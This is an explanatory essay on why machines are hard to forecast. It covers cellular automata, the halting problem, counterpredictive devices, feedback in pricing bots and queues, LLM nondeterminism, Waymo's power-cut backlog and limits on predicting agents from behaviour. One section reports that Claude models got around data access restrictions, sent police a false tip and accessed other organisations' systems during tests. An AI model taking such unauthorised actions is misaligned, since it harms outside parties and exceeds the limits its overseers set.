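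The main evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut is that people have failed to find one. Wolfram tried statistical tests and neural networks without success, and he strongly suspects that no shortcut exists. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because mathematicians assumed until the 1990s that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, and in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it.

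Proofs have come slowly. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) showed that the middle column never settles permanently on one colour. It left open whether the column eventually alternates between black and white or repeats some longer pattern. In October 2026, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website on the problem, still listed whether a shortcut exists as an open question.

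Even if rule 30 is irreducible, an observer with a faster computer can forecast it. A machine that displays one row of the pattern every second will take eleven and a half days to reach the millionth row, which an ordinary modern computer can reach in minutes. Irreducibility means the observer must do about as much computation as the machine, which is a serious obstacle only if the machine is about as fast as any computer the observer can use.

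### Asking a coarser question

Observers seldom need to know the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used this to answer Wolfram. They looked for ways to blur an automaton so that the blurred picture followed a rule of its own. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
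2. Choose a way to summarise each block, such as "black if every cell in it is black, otherwise white".
3. Check whether the summaries after *N* steps depend only on the summaries before.

If the check succeeds for every possible starting row, the observer can ignore the individual cells and run only the summaries. Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random and may be irreducible, though nobody has proved this. With blocks of three cells and the summary just described, it turns into rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step before. This happens because rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only beneath five black cells in a row. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end in every step. A stretch 30 cells wide will be gone after 15 steps, whatever the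 cells around it do. An observer can forecast this at once without knowing what the small-scale pattern will look like.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some kind of exact summary for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. One of these, rule 184, is a crude model of cars on a single-lane road. Its summary groups cells into pairs and distinguishes empty road, moving traffic and jams.

This is a strong reply to the claim that irreducible systems cannot be forecast, but some of the 240 successes give forecasts of little use. The best test case is rule 110, which is universal. Its simplest summary records only whether a block of five cells is white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 can never produce that pattern, so the forecast is always "no", which is correct but tells an observer little. Other summaries of rule 110 keep nearly all the detail, such as 63 of the 64 possible blocks of six cells. Israeli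 and Goldenfeld found no workable summary for the other 16 rules, which include rule 30. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they say they suspect that they only lacked the computing power.

An office contains roughly 10<sup>27</sup> air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The occupants can still forecast the room's temperature an hour from now. However, an aggregate quantity that is easy to forecast, such as temperature, may not be the one an observer needs to know.

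### The halting problem

Some questions about a machine have no time limit. The most famous is whether a program will ever stop. Work that Turing published in 1936 led to a proof that no general method can answer it.

Suppose that somebody has written a perfect forecaster, *H*. It takes the text of any program and any input, and after a finite time it correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then use *H* as a part of another program, *D*, which does the following:

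1. It takes the text of a program *P*.
2. It uses *H* to forecast what *P* will do when *P* receives its own text as input.
3. If the forecast is "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If the forecast is "runs for ever", *D* stops.

When *D* runs on its own text, it loops for ever if *H* forecasts that it will stop, and stops if *H* forecasts that it will run for ever. The forecast is wrong either way, so a perfect *H* cannot exist.

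Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of how it looks in a table. Each row below is a program and each column is an input:

| | Text of *A* | Text of *B* | Text of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program *A* | **stops** | runs on | stops |
| Program *B* | stops | **stops** | runs on |
| Program *C* | runs on | stops | **runs on** |
| Program *D* | runs on | runs on | stops |

*D* reverses the bold entries on the diagonal, so it differs from *A* on the first input, from *B* on the second and from *C* on the third. If the table listed every program, *D* would have to differ from all of them, including itself.

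*H* has the complete text of *D*, so the difficulty does not come from missing information. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, adds that a deterministic computer can contain a complete description of itself but still cannot predict everything it will do.

Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to other properties of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can tell which programs have it.

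For example, no method can always tell whether a program prints "7" whatever the input. To find out whether some program *P* stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs *P*, ignores the result, and then prints "7". The new program prints "7" on every input if *P* stops, and otherwise prints nothing. A method that could always tell these cases apart would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other properties. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page, or about what the program does within a fixed number of steps.

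### How much do these theorems matter to a forecaster?

These theorems rule out a single method that is right about all programs. They do not identify any particular program that nobody can forecast, so it does not follow, as people sometimes conclude, that nobody can forecast what software will do.

A program that counts down from ten to zero will obviously stop. More generally, a program always stops if every loop in it has a fixed limit on its repetitions and no part of it calls itself. Programmers who need a guarantee can write programs this way. Other programs are harder to predict. A short program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. To forecast that this program never stops, someone had to prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

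By sometimes returning "don't know", a checking tool can also avoid the limits set by the theorems. Such a tool can be right about every program it accepts, and an engineer can rewrite any program it doesn't accept.

Most forecasts also cover a limited time. A driver wants to know whether the software controlling the brakes will respond within a tenth of a second, not just eventually. An observer can settle any question about what a program does in a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. Wolfram (1985) notes that simulating a cellular automaton shows whether a pattern dies out within any chosen number of steps, but there may be no limit on how long it takes to learn the pattern's ultimate fate.

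Running a program may be the best general way to predict what it will do. Suppose a method could always tell, in under half a million steps, whether a program stops within a million. A version of *D* could apply this method to itself and still have half a million steps left to do the opposite of what was predicted. So no method can always be that much faster than running the program. The diagonal argument thus supports a limited form of Wolfram's claim, although it doesn't show whether the claim holds for rule 30.

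The theorems concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so with constant input it must eventually either stop or start repeating itself. An observer could in principle wait to see which happens, but this may take far too much computation, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states.

### A machine that reads its own forecast

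The diagonal argument applies even to a simple machine that can't get stuck in an endless loop. Imagine a lamp with a slot for a card that forecasts whether the lamp will be on or off for the next minute. If the card says "on", the lamp stays off, and if the card says "off", it lights up. The lamp is deterministic and its rule is easy to learn, but any forecast put in the slot will be wrong.

In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) adapts an argument of this kind from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Someone who knows all the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe forecasts what a person will do and tells them beforehand, but the person has a policy of doing the opposite. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael replaces the person with a counterpredictive device, a machine built to act against any forecast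 of its behaviour that someone reveals to it. She asks what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intellect had to reveal its forecast to such a device.

The intellect would fail to forecast the lamp, but this does not count against determinism. The lamp's output depends on its input, which here is the forecast written on the card. Each possible card leads to exactly one result, but the observer cannot write a correct forecast because no card matches the result it produces.

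Some machines that react to forecasts can still be forecast correctly. Suppose another lamp sets its brightness to 100% minus whatever percentage is on the card. A forecast of 80% produces 20%, but a forecast of 50% comes true. Svozil states that, in general, the argument works only if the machine's reaction makes every possible forecast wrong.

Giving a probability does not solve the forecaster's problem. Suppose the card gives the probability *q* that the first lamp will light, and the machine is built to produce whichever outcome is less likely according to the card. If *q* is one half or more, the lamp stays off and the Brier score is *q*². If *q* is lower, the lamp lights and the score is (1 − *q*)². The best (lowest) score the forecaster can get is 0.25, at *q* = 1/2, which is the same as for someone who knows nothing about the machine.

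The observer can still predict the lamp correctly if she keeps her real forecast from the machine. She puts a card marked "on" into the slot and writes "off" in her notebook. The forecast in the notebook is right every time, because the lamp reacts only to the card.

Keeping the forecast secret only helps, however, if the machine cannot work it out for itself. *D* contains a copy of *H*, so it can compute *H*'s forecast without being told and then do the opposite. A machine with a copy of the observer's method, the same information and enough time could likewise compute the forecast in the notebook and do something else. It cannot do this if it lacks any of the three, for example if it has to act before it could finish the calculation.

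### Randomising on purpose

A machine can also make itself hard to forecast without knowing anything about the forecast. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If a machine follows a pattern, an opponent who works it out can win every round.

Suppose instead that the machine shows heads with probability *m*, and the opponent shows heads with probability *h*. The chance of a match is

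*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)

If *m* is one half, the opponent's chance of winning is one half whatever *h* is, so the opponent cannot improve the odds. If the machine favours heads even slightly, with *m* = 0.6, the opponent can show heads every time and win 60% of the rounds.

The opponent may study the machine's entire program and accurately forecast that it will show heads with probability one half. This forecast gives the opponent no advantage, so the machine does not have to take it as input and do the opposite. It needs only a source of randomness that the opponent cannot predict, such as a physical process or a secure pseudorandom generator whose key the opponent does not have.

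The difference between the two machines appears when the observer keeps the forecast secret:

| Machine | Best Brier score if the machine sees the forecast | Best Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp that does the opposite | 0.25 | 0 |
| The machine that plays at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As with the roulette wheel, randomising makes individual choices unpredictable but not their average. If a security robot picks at random each hour which of two doors to check, a burglar who has read its program cannot tell which door it will visit at midnight, but its owner can predict that it will check each door about half the time.

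## How do unpredictable surroundings make a machine hard to forecast?

Irregular surroundings can make a machine hard to forecast even if it has no chaos, secret key or random source of its own. The American social scientist Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with an ant crossing a beach. The ant is heading home, but it has to go around a steep dune and a pebble and stop to meet another ant, so its path is crooked and hard to describe. Simon argued that this complexity comes mostly from the beach. The ant may follow only a few simple rules, and another small creature heading to the same place might take a similar path.

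Suppose an ant must cross 20 squares to reach its nest. It walks straight across a clear square, and if a square has a pebble in it, the ant goes round the pebble on the right. An observer can learn this rule in a minute. But each square may or may not contain a pebble, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible arrangements of pebbles, and each produces a different track. An observer who has a map of the pebbles can draw the track before the ant sets out. If the observer has no map and every arrangement is equally likely, the chance of drawing the track correctly is about one in a million.

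If an ant walking home across a beach turns only to avoid pebbles, all the uncertainty about its path comes from the beach. Some machines are easier to forecast than their inputs. An ant large enough to walk over the pebbles would go straight home on every beach, so an observer could forecast its path without knowing where the pebbles were.

Simon thought that people, too, are quite simple apart from their surroundings, partly because he counted much of what a person remembers as part of the surroundings. His idea fits a machine with a large memory less well if the memory counts as part of the machine, as it does here. An observer can test how far the idea applies by putting different machines in the same surroundings and the same machine in different surroundings. If behavior changes with the surroundings but hardly changes with the machine, a forecaster should spend the available time studying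 the surroundings.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Even an exact model of a machine gives only conditional forecasts: if this input arrives, that output will follow. To get an unconditional forecast, the observer also needs the probability of each input:

chance of an output = sum, over all possible inputs, of (chance of the input × chance of the output given that input)

Suppose a greenhouse window opens when the outside air is above 25 °C and closes otherwise. If the weather service gives a 30% chance that it will be that warm at noon tomorrow, there is a 30% chance that the window will be open then. The gardener can improve on this only by finding a better weather forecast. Beyond about two weeks, meteorologists can do little better than quote the average for the time of year, so nobody can forecast the window much better than that, even though it is operated by just a thermometer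 and a motor.

Mistakes in forecasting the inputs also cause mistakes in forecasting the machine. If the 30% chance of warm weather came from the records of a cooler decade and the true chance is now 50%, the forecast for the window is 20 percentage points too low, which adds (0.3 − 0.5)², or 0.04, to its expected Brier score. Testing the window would not reveal this mistake. If an engineer warms the sensor a hundred times and the window opens every time, the test confirms that the window opens when the sensor is warm, but it doesn't show how often that will happen in July.

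### When outputs change later inputs

Many machines change their own later inputs, unlike the ant, which barely changes the beach. Suppose the gardener moves the sensor inside the greenhouse. When the sun heats the air past 25 °C, the window opens, hot air escapes and the sensor cools until the window closes again. Each response counteracts the input that caused it. If the air outside is cooler than 25 °C, the gardener can forecast that a sunny greenhouse will stay close to 25 °C, even without knowing when clouds will pass.

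Ashby similarly described regulation as stopping disturbances from reaching whatever the regulator protects. The irregularity of the weather instead shows up in the movements of the window, which opens and closes as the clouds come and go. The loop has made the temperature easier to forecast, but forecasting whether the window will be open at 2.15 still requires knowing about the clouds.

Feedback can also amplify a change instead of counteracting it. A machine with a very simple rule can then behave very differently from what its owner expected.

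### Two programs and a book about flies

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. He watched the prices and worked out that two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using programs that reacted to each other. About once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's program set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's.

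Both rules made business sense. A seller who slightly undercuts a rival will have the cheapest copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more. It could still hope to attract orders because it had many good customer ratings.

Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Starting from the prices that the laboratory found, the two rules give:

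| Rounds later | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The last figure matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives for 18 April. At this rate, a book that started at $50 would reach $23.7 million in 55 rounds, or about eight weeks.

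More generally, if one seller multiplies by *a* and the other by *b*, then

price after *n* rounds = starting price × (*ab*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The price rises if *ab* is more than 1 and falls if it is less. With profnath's multiplier *a* at 0.9983, the price rises whenever bordeebook's multiplier *b* is above about 1.0017. If *b* had also been 0.9983, the price would have halved about every 204 rounds. Profnath's owner therefore could not have learned from profnath's program alone whether the price would rise or fall, because that also depends on *b*. The conditional forecast that profnath's price would be 0.9983 times bordeebook's stayed correct up to the peak.

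An observer who treats the two programs as one machine has a much easier task. Each program's input is the other's output, so the observer needs no outside information and can work out both multipliers from two or three days of prices. This observer would have forecast about $30 million for bordeebook's copy in the round after the peak. But somebody at profnath noticed the price and cut it to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. The combined model left out the people who could overrule the programs. Once profnath's new price was known, the model was accurate again for bordeebook.

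### An input that the user cannot see

Either bookseller could have looked up the rival's price, but the user of a language model usually can't see how busy the server is, even though this can change the answer. Thinking Machines showed this effect in a test where 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers without any random draws.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which engineers gave the large model Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about where Feynman, the American physicist, was born. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

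A forecaster could thus predict the words at the first point where the answers diverge with more than 99% accuracy, but the best single guess at the whole answer would be right only 7.8% of the time. Much of the difference comes from feedback, because a language model takes its earlier tokens as part of the input for the next one, and a single changed word alters the input for everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, describes the same process in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Small rounding differences in the early tokens grow into different lines of reasoning and can affect the model's accuracy. Changing the batch size or the number or version of the processors can start this process.

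The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Many engineers had attributed the variation to the processor's cores, which work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' engineers tested part of this explanation by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times, and the result was the same to the last bit. They traced the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can add up all the terms for its own share of the work. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines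 the partial sums, which changes the rounding.

The engineers fixed this by making the software group the terms the same way for every batch size. For instance, it can always split a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 answers then agreed, though the software ran more slowly. A forecaster no longer needs to know the server's load, which is still as hard to forecast as before.

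### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for traffic signals that lose power. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. During this power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested checks at about the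 same time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for a reply and added to the congestion.

Queueing theory explains why a system that copes with small power cuts can fail in a large one. Suppose that one team handles requests one at a time, at an average of ten a minute, and that both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. In the long run,

average time to an answer = 1 / (requests the team can handle per minute − requests that arrive per minute)

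| Requests a minute | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 1 minute |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | No limit; about 12 minutes after the first hour, and rising |

Going from 5 requests a minute to 9 adds 48 seconds to the wait, while going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine minutes. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. An observer who had seen only the waiting times on quiet days would have no reason to expect such a large increase.

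An observer who studied a single junction could also miss how failures coincide. Suppose two cities each have 1,000 traffic signals, and any given signal is dark on one day in 1,000. In the first city the signals fail independently, so ten or more are dark on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. In the second they share a power supply and all fail together, so every signal is dark on one day in 1,000. The records for any one signal would look alike in the two cities, and so would the average number of dark signals per day. An observer would have to compare signals on the same day to tell which city is at risk of a backlog.

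Feedback probably made matters worse. A car that stops to wait for an answer becomes an obstacle that the vehicles behind it must respond to. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that stalled, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its 7,000 crossings. The account does support the explanation that a car's behaviour at a dark signal depended on how many other cars were requesting help. Waymo eventually paused the service and brought the cars back in waves. It then began updating the fleet with information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively.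 The update gives each car an input it lacked before and should reduce the number of cars waiting for an answer.

### A test that reached real websites

Waymo knew that its cars were on public streets, but the people who test a machine may be wrong about which environment it is in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites. Some got around data access restrictions, and others submitted sensitive forms.

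Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model was given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police website about unsolved murders, and the model sent a false tip through its form. The instructions had banned several kinds of action, including logging in, entering personal data and making purchases. They did not ban submitting forms, according to a passage of Anthropic's report that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An invented form entry does little harm on most web pages, but pages chosen at random from the whole web will sometimes include one where it does more.

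Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to the models' tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping, which concerns how the machine responds to its inputs rather than its surroundings. Those cases required both this tendency and an open internet connection. A model in a sealed test could not have affected a real website, and a model that stopped at every obstacle would have done much less. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects in the real world. It has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which leaves fewer things in the environment for an observer to list.

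In an earlier set of tests, the designers' description of the environment was false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search missed some tests that were also connected. After finding a fourth case among them, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

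### Known variation, rare events and gaps in the list

The less a forecaster knows about the possible inputs from a machine's surroundings, the harder the machine is to forecast. Some inputs vary in a familiar way. The owner of a motion-activated lamp who has counted passers-by for a year, or a server operator who has records of the server's load, cannot say what will happen in the next second but can give probabilities that are accurate over many seconds. More records make these probabilities more exact.

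An observer may know that rare events can happen, but the records contain too few of them to give reliable probabilities. How much testing would help is a separate statistical problem. A city-wide power cut is an example of a rare event. Waymo had already dealt with smaller power cuts, but it lacked experience of how requests for help would pile up during a much larger one.

Other events are missing from the list. Neither bookseller seems to have considered a rival whose program would multiply the price it had just copied, so neither could have given this a probability. Whether an event is missing depends on the observer. Someone who has never heard of batches would not expect other people's requests to change a language model's answer, while the engineer who runs the server can see the load on a graph.

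An observer can allow for gaps in a list of possible events by reserving some probability for "something else". If a forecaster divides all the probability among the listed events and an unlisted one happens, the log score is infinite because that event's stated probability was zero. Reserving 1% would have reduced the loss to about 6.6 bits, and would add only about 0.015 bits each time a listed event occurred.

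There is even a way to estimate how large the reserve should be. In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Turing:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If a delivery robot has met 10,000 obstacles, and 40 were of kinds it met only once, the chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If the robot meets 500 obstacles a day, an observer should expect it to meet about two new kinds tomorrow. This estimate assumes that obstacles arrive independently and that the mix stays the same, so it would fail on the day of a power cut or a street carnival, when many unfamiliar things arrive together.

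An observer may still not know what the machine will do when something new arrives. Once somebody has thought of a possible input, an observer with an exact model can work out the response before that input occurs. Either bookseller could have tried a rival's multiplier of 1.27 on a calculator and seen the price climb after a few rounds.

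## Can past behaviour show what a machine will do in new conditions?

Most observers have only a record of what a machine has done under particular conditions, not an exact model of it. A distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which the machine was trained or observed.

A change in conditions causes little trouble for a forecast if it only alters how often familiar conditions occur. Suppose a driverless car completes 95% of its journeys on straight roads and 40% on winding ones. If four journeys in five are on straight roads, it completes 84% overall. If its owner moves to the hills, where seven journeys in ten are on winding roads, an observer can use the same rates to forecast that it will complete 56.5%. That forecast is right only if winding roads in the hills affect the car as winding roads did before. If the hills get snow and the old neighbourhood never did, the record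 has no figure for snow. To forecast behaviour in conditions the record doesn't cover, the observer needs some idea of why the machine does what it does.

### Beliefs and aims as a forecasting tool

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described one way to get such an idea, which he called the intentional stance. The observer treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and forecasts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but can forecast that it will take an undefended queen, because it plays as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. This method also works in new positions, which no table of past moves would cover.

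This works even if the program has no mind. "Belief" and "want" are the observer's shorthand for a pattern in the machine's behaviour, and they are useful as long as the forecasts come true.

Forecasting from past behaviour is difficult because different beliefs can fit the same behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, mention a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. A naturalist who used this belief to forecast what bears will do as the climate warms could be wrong. Cold weather and short days have always come together, so the bear's behaviour fits equally well with a belief that short days make food scarce. In a warm December, only a bear with the belief about short days would hibernate.

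### What the observer may assume

Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated how far a record of an agent's behaviour narrows down what it will do in new conditions. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world. Such a model has a rule for working out each variable's value from other variables and hidden factors. To see what would happen if somebody held a variable fixed, one replaces its rule with the fixed value and works through the remaining rules.

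They also assume that the agent always picks the decision with the best expected result according to its own model, and that the observer knows how good each result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their last assumption, which they call grounding, is that the agent's model is right about the conditions in which the observer has watched it, so each decision has the results the agent expects. The observer has seen the results of every possible decision, including those the agent seldom takes.

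Few real observers are this well placed, so anything that remains unpredictable here will usually be at least as hard to predict in practice.

An internal model is valid if it fits both the record and the assumptions. An agent is weakly predictable under a given change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every valid model. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

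### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments and aims for as many good outcomes as possible. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe which type a patient is:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
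| 1 | 1 | bad | good |
| 2 | 0 | bad | good |
| 3 | 0 | good | bad |
| 4 | 1 | good | good |
| 5 | 0 | bad | bad |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so under ordinary conditions an observer can forecast that the AI will choose treatment 1.

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who were at that level anyway. But nobody has ever seen a patient of type 2, 3 or 5 with blood pressure at level 1, so the AI's choice depends on what its internal model implies about them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that the AI might have, here called A and B:

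| Patient type, with the second drug | A: treatment 0 | A: treatment 1 | B: treatment 0 | B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | good | bad | good |
| 2 | bad | bad | good | bad |
| 3 | bad | good | good | bad |
| 4 | good | good | good | good |
| 5 | bad | good | good | bad |
| Good outcomes | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 for these patients if it had model A and treatment 0 if it had model B. Both models reproduce the first table exactly, so the observer could not tell which one the AI has by watching it treat more ordinary patients, however many.

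If the AI has model B, reweighting the record, as with the car on winding roads, gives the wrong forecast here. Among patients whose blood pressure was already at level 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which suggests that the AI will choose treatment 1. But patients whom the drug brings to level 1 are of different types from those who were already there, and a patient's type affects both blood pressure and the outcome.

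### Where −0.4 and −0.8 come from

The observer can calculate how far apart the valid models may be. In the record, 40% of patients had blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, or 0.4 of all patients, and treatment 0 worked for half of them, or 0.2. The drug makes no difference to these patients. For the other 60%, a valid model may imply anything from complete failure to complete success. With the drug, therefore,

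success of treatment 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

success of treatment 0 lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The preference gap is the AI's expected success with one treatment minus its expected success with the other. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 does better in every valid model, which means the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 must be above zero. That gap is −0.4, so treatment 0 can be better by as much as 40 percentage points, as it is in model B. The lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either. The record still narrows the possibilities, because without it both gaps could have been as low as −1.

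The same calculation shows when a forecast would succeed. Suppose that the treatments work as before for patients at level 1, but that a share *q* of patients were already at that level. Treatment 1 then succeeds for at least *q* of all patients, and treatment 0 for at most *q*/2 + (1 − *q*), so treatment 1 is certain to do better if *q* is above two thirds. If *q* were 90%, treatment 1's success rate would be higher by at least 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose it.

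### The general results

Theorem 1 extends this comparison to any agent and any change that fixes some variables at known values *z*. The agent may also see some facts about the case, its context *c*, before it decides. For each decision *d*, the observer needs three figures from the record:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P<sub>d</sub>*(*z*) | Share of cases in which the variables had the values *z* anyway |
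| *P<sub>d</sub>*(*c*, *z*) | Share of cases in which they did and the context was also *c* |
| *E<sub>d</sub>* | Average result in the cases with both *c* and *z* |

The lowest and highest results that a valid model can imply for *d* are

low(*d*) = *E<sub>d</sub>* × *P<sub>d</sub>*(*c*, *z*) / (*P<sub>d</sub>*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P<sub>d</sub>*(*z*))

high(*d*) = (*E<sub>d</sub>* × *P<sub>d</sub>*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P<sub>d</sub>*(*z*)) / (*P<sub>d</sub>*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P<sub>d</sub>*(*z*))

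The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, *d* and *d*′, for which

low(*d*) − high(*d*′) > 0

The observer can then rule out *d*′. The term 1 − *P<sub>d</sub>*(*z*) is the share of cases that the record does not cover. The first formula counts all these cases as failures, and the second counts them all as successes. In the medical example the AI sees no context, so both denominators equal 1 and the formulas again give 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. For strong predictability, one decision must beat every other decision in this comparison.

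Because the condition is "if and only if", whenever the comparison fails, one can construct two internal models that both fit the record but imply different answers about which decision is better. Analysing the same record more cleverly would therefore not help.

According to Theorem 2, it helps to watch the agent in several environments where some variables are already fixed. For each decision, the observer can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from any of them. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of its ordinary patients match both. If the treatments work as before for those who match, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.3 − 0.85 = −0.55. Suppose a second hospital already gives everyone the planned diet, and 80% of its patients have the right blood pressure. The lower bound from that hospital is 0.8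 − 0.6 = 0.2, which rules out treatment 0. An extra environment can never make the bounds worse, but it helps most when it is close to the conditions the agent will meet.

Theorem 3 covers the opposite situation, in which the agent learns that something about certain variables has changed but nobody specifies how. The observer then cannot rule out any decision in any context, however long the record is, because every gap could be as low as −1.

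Knowing a little about the change can help. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1 for unknown reasons. Theorem 4 shows that the lowest gap is at least about −0.56 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. These bounds are still too weak to rule anything out, but the theorem is conservative and can miss cases where the agent is predictable.

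Past behaviour cannot reveal some of the beliefs that an observer might attribute to an agent. For example, it cannot show whether a lending program expects that an applicant would fare the same as a member of another group. No record shows the same person in both groups, and Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the program expecting no difference.

### Looser assumptions

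Real agents have imperfect models and may pursue something slightly different from the goal that people gave them. Bellot and colleagues reworked the medical example to allow for this:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
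| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's idea of health may have nothing to do with the outcomes | −1 | −1 |

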